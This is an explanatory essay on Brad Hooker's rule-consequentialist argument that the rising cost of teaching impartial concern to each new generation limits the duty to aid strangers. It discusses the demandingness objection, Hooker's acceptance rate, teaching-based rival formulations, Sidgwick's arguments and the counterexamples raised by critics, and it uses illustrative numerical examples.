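# Hooker's argument that the costs of teaching morality limit the duty to help others

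## The theory behind the argument and the problem it addresses

Rule consequentialism is the moral theory that an act is wrong if the code of rules with the best expected consequences forbids it. The idea goes back at least to George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that people should follow rules chosen for the public good. Brad Hooker, a philosopher at the University of Reading, gave the theory its most discussed recent form in his book *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). One question the book addresses is how much people owe to strangers in need. Hooker argues that they owe quite a lot, but less than everything they could give. In his view, the cost of bringing up each new generation to accept a more demanding morality limits the duty.

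### How much must one give?

Hooker is responding to a difficulty for a simpler theory, act consequentialism, which holds that an act is wrong if some available alternative would have had better consequences. Suppose a woman on an average salary in a rich country has $1,000 to spare. She could buy a sofa or give the money to a famine relief agency, which would use it to feed starving people. Giving has the better consequences, so keeping the money is wrong. The next month she has another $1,000, and the agency has more people to feed. Giving again has the better consequences, because last month's gift has made her slightly poorer but doesn't otherwise affect what this month's money can do, and the same is true the month after that.

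Her gifts will hurt more as her savings shrink, since a given sum usually matters more to a person who has little. But the recipients have far less than she has, so for a long time the money will still do more good with them. She may stop only when another gift would hurt her more than it would help them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* explains, citing Peter Singer's work on famine relief, she might not reach that point until she is no better off than they are. The same reasoning applies to her time. She may not spend an evening watching television if she could do more good at the food bank, or work at the food bank if she could do still more good delivering medical aid abroad.

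Many people conclude that something is wrong with the theory. According to this demandingness objection, a moral theory is implausible if it requires too much sacrifice. Sauchelli (2025), in *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*, separates two complaints that are often combined under this name. One is that the theory requires impartiality, so the woman may not favor herself or her family over strangers. The other is that it requires her to do as much good as she can, so doing a lot is never enough if she could do more. A theory could make either demand without the other, but the donation case involves both.

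Some consequentialists reply that people know their own and their families' needs best, and so do the most good by helping themselves and their families. That is true up to a point, but the woman can hardly doubt that $1,000 does more for a starving family than for her living room. Others, including Singer, accept the demands and say the fault lies with us. David Sobel's reply is the hardest to answer. *The Demandingness Objection* retells his case of Joe, who has two healthy kidneys, and Sally, who will die without one of them. If the size of Joe's loss makes it unreasonable to demand his kidney, Sally can complain about the size of her own loss under a morality that lets him keep it. Defenders of the objection answer that it counts only losses to the person who has the duty, but this gives Sally no reason to accept that restriction. The objection persuades people who are already confident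 that morality lets the woman keep some of her salary, and Hooker is content to start from that belief.

A theory can also ask too little. Driver (2002), in her review of *Ideal Code, Real World*, points out that act consequentialists could escape the objection that their theory asks too much by no longer requiring the best possible results. They would then hold satisficing consequentialism, which permits any act whose results are good enough. Hooker, in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, answers with a case adapted from Tim Mulgan. You can press a button that saves fifty people from terrible pain, or another that saves forty-nine, or neither, and none of these choices requires any sacrifice from you. If saving forty-nine is good enough, satisficing consequentialism permits you to leave the fiftieth person in pain for no reason, which most people are sure is wrong.

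So Hooker needs a theory somewhere in between. In *Acts or rules?*, an essay on Singer's ethics, he says you are allowed to spend your Sunday afternoons improving your amateur painting or tennis, even though lonely people in the local rest home would benefit more from a visit. He also says it is wrong to choose a trivial benefit for yourself over an equally likely and massive benefit to others. He admits that there is no agreement on where the line between these cases falls, and that there may be no exact line.

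### Hooker's principle

In Hooker's full statement of the theory, an act is wrong if and only if the ideal code forbids it. The ideal code is the one that would have the highest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalized it. Value means well-being, with some extra weight for the worst off, and the calculation includes every cost of getting people to internalize the code. If several codes tie, the ideal code is the one closest to conventional morality.

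Act consequentialists also recommend rules for everyday use, because people who calculate the consequences of every act run out of time, make mistakes and favor themselves. They disagree with Hooker about what makes an act wrong. Suppose the woman follows a sensible rule about giving and keeps what the rule lets her keep. An act consequentialist can praise her for following it and excuse her from blame, but must still hold that she acted wrongly whenever another gift would have done more good. On Hooker's theory, she did nothing wrong if the rule belongs to the ideal code.

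A code whose only rule was "maximize the good" would bring back all the old demands, but Hooker thinks it would do badly and so would not be the ideal code. People could no longer rely on one another once they knew that their neighbors would steal or break promises whenever doing so would produce more good. Getting people to adopt the rule would also take a great deal of effort. Both facts count against the rule because of how Hooker compares codes. His principle has several parts, and most of them affect how much the ideal code requires people to give.

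**Internalization.** To internalize a rule is to come to hold it as part of one's conscience. A person who has internalized a rule against lying has a motive not to lie, feels guilty if she does and disapproves of others who do. Paulson (2024), in *Internalizing rules*, finds lists of this kind throughout the literature and objects that they give the signs of internalization without explaining what it is. Hooker speaks of a conscience "of a certain shape" but does not discuss how it gets that shape. Paulson proposes that the learner gradually takes over the teacher's job. Children of two or three repeat an adult's instructions while ignoring them. At four or five they begin to instruct themselves aloud and to follow their own instructions. Later they do this silently, and eventually they simply see a situation as calling for the act. Hooker's argument does not depend on this account, but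 an argument about the costs of internalization would be stronger with some account of the process.

Early rule consequentialists ranked codes by the results of people complying with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), which Hooker wrote, gives reasons to consider other effects too. A rule that people have taken to heart can reassure or deter them, apart from the acts it leads to. It can also change what they care about, perhaps for the worse. Teaching the rule has costs as well, which are easily confused with the costs of complying with it. The money a person gives away because she follows a rule of aid is a compliance cost. Internalization costs, on which Hooker bases his limit on aid, are everything lost in getting her and nearly everyone else to accept the rule in the first place: the teachers' time and effort, the children's effort and distress,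 and any weakening of other valuable motives.

**The overwhelming majority.** Some people will not internalize a moral code, however well it is taught. If the comparison of codes assumed that everyone did, the ideal code would have no rules about punishment, since these would do no good in a world without offenders and teaching them would still have costs. Hooker therefore assumes that about 90% of people internalize the code. Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, describe this figure as a compromise, close enough to 100% to preserve the idea that moral rules are for the whole of society but far enough below it to take account of people who don't comply. The 90% covers every social and economic group, so a rule of aid has to be worth teaching to the poor as well as the rich.

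This rationale does not favor 90% over 89% or 91%. Hooker and Fletcher concede that it does not compel the choice, but they think the arbitrariness does little harm as long as the resulting rules are plausible. Holly Smith has separately objected that a code's value also depends on what the remaining 10% believe, because a minority with nearly the same morals causes far less trouble than one with radically different morals. Michael Ridge proposed dropping the fixed rate and ranking codes by their average value across all rates of acceptance. Hooker and Fletcher reply that a single extreme value could then decide the ranking. A code worth 100 at each of three rates would rank below a code worth −10 at two of them and 323 at the third, since the second code averages 101.

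They also object that Ridge's theory would probably yield a rule requiring huge sacrifices wherever almost no one else accepts good rules about aid, as is arguably the case now. So the acceptance rate matters a great deal to someone deciding how much to give. But this second objection already assumes that such a rule would be too demanding.

Hooker counts the cost of teaching a code to each new generation, meaning children who have no moral code yet. If he counted the cost of converting adults, then in a society brought up to believe that women should serve men, the pain of giving up that belief would count in favor of keeping it. The theory might also endorse different codes for Michigan and Mississippi in the 1960s, since the move to a non-racist code cost more where racism was more entrenched. Starting with children avoids these problems. It also means that the costs depend on what children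 are like before anyone teaches them morality. Hooker excludes future generations whose nature has been changed by genetic engineering or some other technology. In a footnote to *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, he also excludes any generation for whom some new development has made demanding codes much less costly to internalize.

The expected value of a code is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A code with a 60% chance of producing 5 units of good and a 40% chance of producing 3 units of harm has an expected value of 3 − 1.2, or 1.8. Hooker uses expected value because he ties wrongness to blame, and it would be absurd to blame people for not following rules whose benefits nobody could have foreseen. He accepts that nobody can calculate it precisely for a real moral code, and says in *Acts or rules?* that the best estimates are rough,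 speculative and somewhat impressionistic.

Hooker illustrates priority for the worst off with a society of 10,000 badly off people and 100,000 others. Under one code, the badly off have 1 unit of well-being each and the others have 10, for a total of 1,010,000. Under another, the badly off have 8 and the others 9, for a total of 980,000. The first code has the higher total, but if the well-being of the worst off counts double, the second comes out ahead by 1,060,000 to 1,020,000. Hooker has hesitated over this weighting because it departs from strict impartiality. For aid, the weighting favors a more demanding rule, since the people who would gain are mostly the worst off.

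Hooker lets conventional morality break ties between codes because social change tends to have unexpected effects, usually bad ones, and a code that differs more from the present one leaves more room for them. If the estimates are as rough as he says, many codes may be impossible to tell apart, and the tie-breaker will then bring the duty to aid closer to what people already accept.

### Why the verdict on aid matters to the theory

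Hooker declines to use an argument one might expect from a consequentialist, that the purpose of morality is to produce good and that rule consequentialism is the theory that would produce the most good if people believed it. He thinks the claim about belief is probably right but unsettled. His opponents dispute the premise about the purpose of morality. And a theory that would be useful to believe might still be false.

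Hooker relies instead on reflective equilibrium, the method John Rawls made famous, in which one adjusts general principles and particular moral judgments until they fit each other. Only considered judgments count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, one requirement is that people hold them with confidence. Hooker's example is the conviction that torturing people for fun is wrong. He thinks no theory could be so convincing that we would accept it over such a conviction. He supports rule consequentialism because he thinks it explains these convictions, and justifies them impartially, better than its rivals do.

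This way of arguing lets Hooker answer an old charge that the theory is incoherent, because someone who aims to produce the most good has no reason to obey a rule when breaking it would produce more. Hooker replies that the theory need not include that aim, and the person who follows it need not have it. She may fundamentally want to act in ways she can defend impartially, and believe that rules chosen for their consequences let her do so. She can then keep some of her salary without contradicting herself, even though she knows the money would do more good elsewhere.

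It also puts his theory at risk. Someone who began from a duty to maximize good could accept any verdict on aid, however extreme, as an implication of that duty, but Hooker can't. If the ideal code demanded nearly everything the woman has, or let her ignore the starving, his theory would fit our convictions badly and lose much of its support. A moderate verdict counts in the theory's favor only if it comes from the comparison of codes itself, and not from cost estimates chosen to reach a comfortable answer.

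It is harder to say how much we should rely on convictions about aid. They are less firm than the conviction about torture, as Hooker's remarks about the missing line suggest, and the people who hold them often benefit from them. Some critics suspect that defenders of a limit are protecting their own privileged position. Levy (2008), in *How Not to Argue for Rule-Consequentialism*, notes that Hooker calls his method narrow, rather than wide, reflective equilibrium. The wide method also considers background theories, which could include an account of where our convictions come from, so the critics' suspicion would count for more under it.

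Hooker's conclusion concerns the duty of beneficence, the duty to do good for others, above all those in need, with whom one has no special tie. He holds that this duty requires significant sacrifice, but only up to a limit. The argument has five premises:

1. The ideal code is the one with the greatest expected value net of internalization costs.
2. Those costs rise steeply as a code demands more sacrifice for strangers, because of human psychology.
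3. At some level of demand, the added costs exceed the added benefits.
4. That level is a significant but limited aggregate sacrifice, the sum of what a person gives up for others over a lifetime.
5. What the ideal code requires fixes what morality requires.

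## How the cost of teaching a code enters the comparison

Hooker derives his limit on aid by weighing the benefits of a code against all the costs of bringing people up to accept it. According to his premises, the best code is the one whose benefits exceed its costs by the most, and beyond some level of demand, a stricter code adds more to the costs than to the benefits. Whether a limit follows depends on which costs should be counted and how fast they grow as the code becomes more demanding.

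### From compliance to the cost of teaching

Early rule consequentialists, such as John Austin in 1832, compared codes by the results of people complying with them. This test supports a demanding duty to give aid. A code that requires people to give away half their income beats one that requires a tenth, as long as the extra money does more for the people who receive it than it would have done for the people who earned it. A rule consequentialist who used only this test could ask less than an act consequentialist only because the need would be met sooner with nearly everyone giving.

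Accepting a rule also has effects that don't depend on anyone complying with it. Timothy Miller (2020), in *From Compliance, to Acceptance, to Teaching*, mentions Hooker's example of a rule that endorses retaliation against attackers. If would-be attackers know that people accept this rule, they may never attack, and the rule does good without anyone retaliating. Other effects are bad. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, considers a rule that forbids parents to take a special interest in their own children. The prohibition would distress many parents before they did anything to comply. Some could follow it only by suppressing their affection, which would be bad for them and for their children.

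Counting these effects makes very impartial codes look less attractive, but it still ignores how people come to accept a code. A code that took years of harsh schooling to teach would score the same as one that children picked up easily at home, provided that life afterwards was equally good under both.

Richard Brandt, an American philosopher who defended rule utilitarianism from the 1950s to the 1990s, set the precedent for subtracting the cost of teaching. He still wrote in terms of compliance in 1959, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a series of his works, starting in 1963, for the point that teaching and internalizing rules can be costly. In a passage Adrian Piper quotes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Brandt argues that a perfectly benevolent and rational person would support whichever moral system maximizes expected happiness as a whole. The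 costs of such a system include restrictions on freedom, guilt and the effort of moral education.

Hooker also took from Brandt the 90% acceptance rate and the hope that rule utilitarianism could avoid extreme demands. *The Utilitarian Ethics of R. B. Brandt* (1993), a critical study of Brandt's essays, notes that he thought the demands of act utilitarianism unbearable and suggested that rule utilitarianism could do much better. It adds that philosophers had only recently begun to investigate this suggestion seriously, and cites two articles by Hooker, from 1990 and 1991, as examples.

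Brandt's list mixes costs of different kinds. Guilt lasts as long as a person has a conscience, while the effort of moral education goes into giving people one. Timothy Miller points out that Hooker calculates the value of a code assuming that people have already internalized it, and separately calculates the cost of getting them to do so. Some losses could go into either calculation. If a strict code weakens parents' love for their children, that could count as a bad feature of life under the code or as part of the cost of teaching it. The total is the same either way, as long as the loss is counted only once.

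Hooker expects internalization costs to be greater when a code has more rules, when the rules are more complicated, and when they go against natural inclination. He also counts the benefits of teaching and learning the code, so the internalization cost is a net figure. Teachers may find the work gratifying, and children who learn self-control, trustworthiness and sensitivity to other people's feelings will probably have much better lives. For a mild code, the net cost might even be negative, since a child who learns to share may be better off for it.

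### Code A and Code B

Hooker's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two codes in a worked example. Code A is fairly simple and undemanding, and has an expected value of *n* once people have accepted it. Code B is more complicated and more demanding, and has an expected value of *n* + 5 once people have accepted it. But Code A costs 1 to instil in new generations, while Code B costs 7. Subtracting these costs leaves Code A with *n* − 1 and Code B with *n* − 2, so Code A has the higher expected value overall.

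Code B brings 5 more units of benefit than Code A, and costs 6 more to teach. If it cost only 5 to teach, its value would be *n* and it would rank above Code A. The example shows that teaching costs can reverse a ranking, but it gives no reason to think they do so for any real pair of codes.

The comparison also combines two differences between the codes. Code B is both more complicated and more demanding, and in his 2020 essay Hooker explains that these raise the cost of teaching in different ways. Complicated rules are hard to learn and keep straight, which is a cognitive problem. Demanding rules meet with resistance because people care far more about themselves and those close to them than about strangers, which is a problem of motivation. A rule of aid can be extremely demanding yet simple enough for a child to memorize in a few seconds, such as "give away half of what you earn." The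 cost of complexity therefore does not limit the duty to help strangers, and Hooker's argument about aid has to rely on motivation alone. Complexity may even count against his own rule, since people who follow it have to consider what they have given up over a whole lifetime.

The argument also doesn't depend on demanding rules being impossible to teach. Timothy Miller considers the suggestion that judging codes by their acceptance already excludes overly complex rules, because human beings could not internalize them. He answers that the theory must consider whether getting people to internalize a rule would be cost-effective, not just whether they could do it. The same applies to rules that demand great sacrifice. Some people give away most of what they have, so a conscience of that kind is possible, but Hooker claims that producing it in 90% of people would cost more than it is worth.

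### Where the best rule lies

The same reasoning applies to any number of codes. Let *d* be the sacrifice that a rule of aid requires. Let *B(d)* be the good that results when people follow the rule, minus what they give up by following it, and let *C(d)* be the internalization cost. The value of the code is then:

*V(d) = B(d) − C(d)*

Raising *d* improves the code as long as the extra sacrifice adds more to *B* than to *C*. The best rule sets *d* where one more unit of sacrifice would add the same amount to each, provided that no higher *d* gives a larger *B* − *C*. The curves for *B* and *C* have the same slope at this point.

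Hooker does not set out the argument in this form, and his wording sometimes suggests a different test. Hooker and Fletcher write that at some point the cost of getting people to internalize a more demanding rule would outweigh the benefits of widespread compliance with it. Read literally, this describes the level at which *V* drops below zero and the society would do better with no rule of aid, but the best rule requires less than that. In his 2020 essay, Hooker compares the increase in costs with the increase in benefits, which is the comparison needed to identify the best rule.

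The table uses invented numbers to compare three rules, which require people to give away 1%, 10% or 50% of their income. It gives each rule's value twice, once assuming that stricter rules cost more to teach and once assuming that all three cost the same.

| Income the rule requires | *B* | *C*, rising | *V* | *C*, flat | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 2 | 8 | 40 | −30 |
| 10% | 60 | 12 | 48 | 40 | 20 |
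| 50% | 100 | 70 | 30 | 40 | 60 |

With rising costs, the 10% rule is best. The benefits of the 50% rule still exceed its costs, and a society that taught it would be much better off than one with no rule of aid. But moving from 10% to 50% adds 58 units of cost and only 40 units of benefit.

With flat costs, the 50% rule is still best, because subtracting the same number from every option doesn't change their order. A flat cost can only affect whether any rule of aid is worth teaching. If every rule cost 120, the ideal code would have no rule of aid. So Hooker has to show that the cost of teaching a rule rises with the sacrifice the rule requires, because a high cost alone would not help his argument.

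Even if added costs exceed added benefits at some level, as Hooker's premise requires, a limit does not follow. Suppose that the hard part is getting children to care about strangers at all, and that asking for more adds little cost once they do. The three rules might then cost 2, 55 and 60. Moving from 1% to 10% adds 53 units of cost and only 50 of benefit, but the values of the three rules are 8, 5 and 40, so the most demanding rule is by far the best. A limit follows only if no stricter rule makes up for the loss in value. The argument therefore also needs the premise that costs rise steeply with demand, which depends on what children are naturally like.

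A moderate rule could also come out best for a reason unrelated to teaching. Hooker's comparison assumes that about 90% of people accept the code. If nearly everyone gave a tenth of their income, the money might feed the hungry and treat most curable diseases. A rule requiring half would then take much more from the givers, but the extra money would achieve little. In that case *B* might be 10, 60 and 55 for the three rules. If each rule cost 5 to teach, their values would be 5, 55 and 50. The 10% rule would have the highest value, although it is no easier to teach than the 50% rule.

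The fact that *V* peaks at a moderate level does not by itself show whether teaching costs are responsible. The explanation matters for the woman with $1,000 to spare. Most people around her do not give a tenth of their income, so the need has not run out, and she can hardly excuse herself by pointing to what an imaginary society of givers would have achieved. Hooker and Fletcher say explicitly that their rules on helping others and preventing disaster can require more of a person than would be enough if everyone did their share. When others who could help are unwilling, she must help anyway, up to some total sacrifice. That limit has to come from the rising cost of teaching people to go further.

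### Whose costs count

Hooker assumes that the basic moral rules are the same for everyone, so the cost of a rule of aid includes teaching it to children who will grow up poor. This makes a demanding rule look worse than it would if only the rich had to learn it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that teaching such a rule costs 5 units per child and one child in five will grow up rich enough to do 20 units of good by following it. Teaching the rule to that child alone would yield a net gain of 15. Teaching it to all five costs 25 and produces only 20 units of good, so the rule fails.

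The example is exaggerated, because poor people can help one another too. Hooker says in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* that his rule applies when a poor person can help another poor person, or even a rich one. Still, most of the money would come from the rich, while the costs of teaching would fall on everyone. Hooker assumes a common code, so his comparison excludes teaching a stricter rule only to those likely to have money, as a critic might propose.

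The costs also recur. As Hooker and Fletcher observe, each generation of infants starts out about as selfish as the last, so each has to go through the same effort and turmoil. This does not by itself favor a milder rule, because every generation also produces the benefits of following the rule. It does mean a society can't teach a demanding morality once and enjoy the results forever. A one-time cost of 50 spread over ten generations comes to 5 for each, but a cost of 50 that recurs every generation stays at 50 for each.

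Hooker leaves out the cost of converting adults who already hold another morality. If he counted it, an established prejudice would gain an advantage because it is hard to give up, and the ideal code would vary with local history. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats the first reason as more important, because rule consequentialism should not give weight, even indirectly, to moral ideas that come from other theories. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, he accepts that converting prejudiced adults may be well worth the trouble.

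Leonard Kahn, Dale Miller and Timothy Miller have argued that the theory should allow different codes for different societies instead of aiming for a single code. Brandt also seems to have differed on which costs to count. *The Utilitarian Ethics of R. B. Brandt* notes that he was very clear about counting the cost of maintaining a code, and that his remarks about moral teachers starting from our current situation suggest he also counted the cost of establishing it.

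Hooker leaves out the costs of unlearning, which weakens his case for limiting the duty to help others. Many adults in rich countries grew up thinking of charity as optional, and would strongly resist a rule that required them to give away a large part of their income. If their resistance counted, the costs of a demanding rule would look considerably higher. Because it doesn't count, Hooker has to rely on the costs of teaching the rule to children who have no moral views yet.

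Children need teachers, however, and the teachers already have moral views. Hooker lists this among the unresolved objections in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, crediting it to John Andrews, Robert Ehman and Andrew Moore. If the teachers have not internalized the ideal code, the conflict between what they believe and what they teach will have costs. If they have, someone must explain how. One could reply by imagining a society that has held the code for generations, where parents pass on what they learned as children. The first generation of teachers would then be a problem of transition, like the prejudiced adults, and Hooker could set their costs aside for the same reasons.

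Teaching also happens in stages, which makes the cost of a final code harder to estimate. Parents give a small child a few simple rules, then add to them or qualify them as the child grows up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the code that matters is the one people have at the end of this process. A rule of aid that would overwhelm a five-year-old might therefore be teachable later at an acceptable cost, if it builds on sympathies that earlier lessons have strengthened.

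### Judging codes by the attempt to teach them

Hooker stipulates that 90% of people accept a code and then subtracts the cost of getting them to accept it. Some rule consequentialists think the theory should also drop the stipulation about how many people accept the code. On their teaching formulation, an act is wrong if the code that would be best to teach to everyone forbids it, however well or badly the teaching goes. Some pupils will learn the code as their teachers meant it, others will learn a different version, and a few will learn nothing.

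Tim Mulgan, Dale Miller and Timothy Miller have each defended a version. As Sauchelli explains, Mulgan ranks moral outlooks by the expected results of trying to teach them to the next generation, and like Hooker he sets aside the cost of changing existing beliefs. Dale Miller assumes the same moral education for everyone in a group, and prefers a separate code for each society to a universal one. Timothy Miller compares packages, each made up of a code and the methods of teaching and enforcing it. Enforcement matters for aid because a society that could not easily teach people to give away half their income could still tax them.

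Mulgan has suggested that Hooker's concern with the cost of teaching shows that Hooker, too, is judging attempts to teach a code. Timothy Miller thinks this is a misreading. If Hooker were judging attempts, he would have no reason to ask what acceptance rate to assume, because the rate would be whatever the teaching achieved.

Dropping the fixed rate removes the question of why it should be 90%. But Tobia, in *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions*, objects that Timothy Miller only moves the problem. No teaching method has a guaranteed success rate, so someone still has to decide whether to judge a method by its best result, its average result or something else. A society that sets out to use one method may also end up with another. In one of Tobia's examples, a code has a value of 10 under one of four teaching methods, the highest figure for any pairing of code and method. But the society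 has only a 10% chance of ending up with that method, and the code is worth 2 under the others. Its expected value is therefore 2.8, while another code's is 6.4. Sauchelli likewise concludes, in *Acceptance based or teaching based rule consequentialism* (2024), that teaching formulations are no better than acceptance formulations.

Under the changed formulation, the difficulty of teaching a demanding rule reduces its benefits instead of raising its costs. In a version of the invented example, the same schooling costs 12 whichever rule it teaches, but it gets 90% of pupils to accept the 10% rule and only 40% to accept the 50% rule. If benefits are proportional to the number of people who accept the rule, the benefits of the 50% rule drop from 100 to about 44. Its value is then about 32, compared with 48 for the 10% rule. Teaching costs that are the same for every rule set no limit on aid in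 Hooker's sum, but they do here, because fewer pupils accept the stricter rule.

This assumes that the pupils who don't accept the 50% rule give nothing. They might give 15% or 20%, more than they would have given if their teachers had asked for 10%. Teaching the 50% rule could then have the best results even though most people would fall far short of it. On a teaching formulation, everyone would have a duty to give away half their income, and most people would spend their lives acting wrongly. Hooker's version avoids this result because it counts the full cost of getting 90% of people to accept the 50% rule.

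## Why strong impartial concern is thought costly to instil

Hooker's limit on aid depends on the claim that people resist sacrifice, and resist more strongly as the sacrifice grows. Otherwise, the cost of teaching a rule would not rise with the sacrifice it requires. Hooker thinks people resist in this way because children are strongly partial to themselves and a few others before anyone teaches them morality. He supports this with everyday observation and an argument from the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. Psychologists have since tested parts of the claim.

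### The child in Hooker's account

In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker calls very young children the "raw material" of moral education. They mainly want immediate gratification, and they want to identify with authority figures such as their parents. Moral education has to turn them into people who will give up benefits for the sake of others.

How much learners have to change depends on the code. Under the most impartial code, people would have to give up any benefit whenever someone else would gain even slightly more from it. A girl would have to give her bicycle to any child who would enjoy it a little more, and as an adult she would have to treat her salary and her evenings the same way. Hooker asks his readers to imagine the time, energy and attention it would take to make people that altruistic. He also counts the learners' psychological turmoil and any damage to their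 affection for the people close to them.

These costs probably differ greatly in size. Extra lessons about strangers in need would take up a small part of the years children already spend at school. Turmoil could be a much larger cost, since a person who keeps wanting what her conscience tells her to give away may feel guilty or resentful all her life. Damaged affection could be the largest. Hooker argues that children need someone who knows them well to take special responsibility for them over many years, and that deep friendship may be part of what makes a life good, as well as a means to other goods. A code that destroyed these attachments would have to do an enormous amount of good to be worth teaching, so it matters a great deal whether a demanding rule of aid would weaken them.

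In Hooker's comparison of codes, about 90% of adults follow the rule being taught. This makes teaching look easier, because children who want to be like their parents will pick up a demanding rule more readily if their parents follow it. Sauchelli cites the psychologist Michael Tomasello for the finding that children begin to identify with their group's norms and conform to them at around age three. Teachers therefore have these inclinations to work with as well as partiality.

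### Strong love for a few or weak concern for all

Sidgwick argues in *Methods of Ethics* that utilitarians, although they count everyone's happiness equally, should not encourage a general love of humanity in place of special love for family and friends. He thinks most people can feel strong affection for only a few others, in close relations such as those of the family. If they suppressed these affections, they would feel only "a watery kindness" toward everyone else, a phrase he takes from Aristotle, and this would be too weak to counteract self-love.

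Hooker considers two ways to make people completely impartial. They could come to care about strangers as much as they now care about themselves, their family and their friends, or they could come to care about everyone as little as they now care about strangers. If human nature rules out the first, completely impartial people would care only weakly about everyone. Hooker finds it hard to believe that such a world would be very happy, and suggests that a world where people care strongly about some and weakly about the rest might well be better.

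Sidgwick and Hooker describe different losses. In Sidgwick's version, suppressing a person's other affections leaves her self-love intact, so she becomes selfish, with a little goodwill toward everyone. Strangers would get less from her than they do now. In Hooker's version, her concern for herself weakens too. She would have little enthusiasm for anything, but strangers would not clearly be worse off, because with no strong wish for a sofa, she might give her $1,000 away easily.

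Both versions of the argument concern people who care equally about everyone, but a rule of aid can demand a great deal without requiring equal concern. A woman could give away half her salary and still love her children more than any stranger. She would need a conscience that makes her give, just as an honest person's conscience stops her from cheating strangers, whether or not she loves them. Hooker's notion of internalization does not obviously require equal concern. So even if Sidgwick is right, his argument only counts against codes that forbid people to favor those close to them. A code could let parents put their children first and still require them to give up most of their luxuries.

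Hooker could answer that a large enough sacrifice affects the family too. A parent who gives money to strangers and spends evenings at a food bank has less money for a child's education and less time at home. McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) discuss the case of Peter Singer, who helped his own mother. They suggest that people would praise him for helping strangers if nothing else were at stake, but might condemn him for helping strangers instead of her. A very demanding rule would therefore conflict with loyalty as well as with selfishness. But this conflict grows gradually with the size of the sacrifice, and a rule that took only the money someone would have spent on a sofa would hardly cause it.

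Sidgwick thought that loving a few particular people is the best way for most people to develop a wider benevolence, as far as they are capable of it. He also thought that most people would be happier if they developed their sympathies further than they commonly do. He calls selfishness the most flagrant of all imprudences, because the selfish man soon tires of his pleasures and misses the satisfaction of wider interests. If that is right, the first steps away from selfishness may bring enough happiness to justify teaching them. But Sidgwick was not sure that people could be trained to greatly change the proportion between their love for their families and their sympathy for mankind, and he thought such training would probably not increase happiness overall.

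His evidence came from adults in his own society. He could see that very few of them felt for mankind as they felt for their children, but not how they would have turned out with a different upbringing. This matters for Hooker because his comparison starts with children who have not yet learned any moral code.

### If people could care strongly about everyone

Hooker's second argument grants that Sidgwick may be wrong, and that education might make people completely impartial without draining them of enthusiasm and passion. Even then, Hooker says in his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, making people care as much about every other individual as about themselves would have a prohibitive cost. He concludes that at some point between complete partiality and complete impartiality, the costs of pushing everyone further outweigh the benefits.

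This argument assumes only that the change would be very hard to bring about, which is less than Sidgwick's argument assumes. Hooker offers no separate evidence that the cost would be prohibitive, and seems to rely on the same picture of children as self-centered.

Sidgwick mentions a further cost, which is that sympathy with people in distress is painful. The pain grows with the strength of the sympathy, so it would be greatest if people could feel strong concern for everyone. He thought the pleasures of helping usually outweigh this pain, but not always, especially when the distress is bitter and lasting and the helper can do little about it. A mother who cared about every starving child as she does about her own would spend much of her life in grief. A person who gave the same amount from a sense of duty, without feeling each loss so deeply, would avoid much of this grief.

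Even if the costs of instilling complete impartiality would be far too high, the best level of impartiality could still be far from the level people have now. On a scale from 0 (complete partiality) to 100 (complete impartiality), if 100 has worse results than some lower level, the best level could be 95 or it could be 15. Hooker needs the costs to rise well before 100.

In his 2020 essay, Hooker says that rules of self-sacrifice are harder to get people to internalize the more they are likely to demand, because people naturally care far more about themselves and those close to them than about strangers. For example, a rule that asks a woman for 1% of her salary competes with her wish for a few small luxuries. At 10% it competes with a sofa and perhaps a holiday, and at 50% with her home and what she wants to do for her children. As the rule asks for more, she has to overcome more and stronger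 motives. This makes it likely that the cost of teaching the rule rises with its demands, although it gives no figure for the cost at any level.

The 90% acceptance rate adds to the difficulty. The more generous children will presumably accept a demanding rule first, so to reach 90% of a generation, teachers must also persuade children who are much more attached to their own interests. The total cost of teaching the rule could therefore be high even if the average child were fairly easy to teach.

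### Self-denying codes that people have learned

Sauchelli doubts that teaching people to be more impartial would be so costly. He points out that societies have taught beliefs and practices that seem to go strongly against people's interests. Novice Buddhists, for example, learn that there is no underlying and enduring self, and several Buddhist schools hold that a person does not literally persist even for a day. Someone who believes this may see less reason to favor her own future over a stranger's, so the belief may support a more impartial ethics.

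Sauchelli's other examples include human sacrifice, suicide attacks, witch hunting, the Inquisition and mass killing for utopian ends. He says it is at best unclear whether teaching these practices, and the beliefs behind them, took great effort, other than perhaps starting very early. If children can learn such things easily, they might also easily learn a demanding duty to strangers, and the ideal code might then be demanding after all.

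The examples show that natural inclination is a poor guide to what people can come to accept, but many of them are bad comparisons for a rule of aid. Witch hunters and inquisitors mostly sacrificed other people. A suicide attacker gives up his own life, but usually for a nation, a faith or a movement, and his hatred of outsiders may help him do it. A teacher of impartial aid could not build on partiality toward a group, as the attacker's teachers did, and would have to get people to make sacrifices for outsiders.

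The Buddhist case is closer, since the teaching is impersonal. But someone can believe that the self is an illusion without having a lifelong motive to give. A novice could accept the doctrine and still keep the larger bowl of rice. Hooker is counting the costs of producing that motive in nearly everyone. Monastic training reaches only a minority, many of whom want it, and it takes up much of their lives. If ordinary people needed similar training to become impartial, the example would support Hooker.

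Sauchelli could point to religion in general to show that success need not be limited to a few. He observes that if atheists are right, the vast majority of people are mistaken about a central part of life. Societies can evidently spread surprising beliefs to nearly everyone, but they have been less successful at getting nearly everyone to live by the most demanding parts of those beliefs, which is what matters for Hooker's premise.

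The examples also do not show that the teaching had low costs. Hooker counts fear, guilt and damaged attachments as costs, and a society that taught children to accept human sacrifice may have caused a great deal of all three without recording them.

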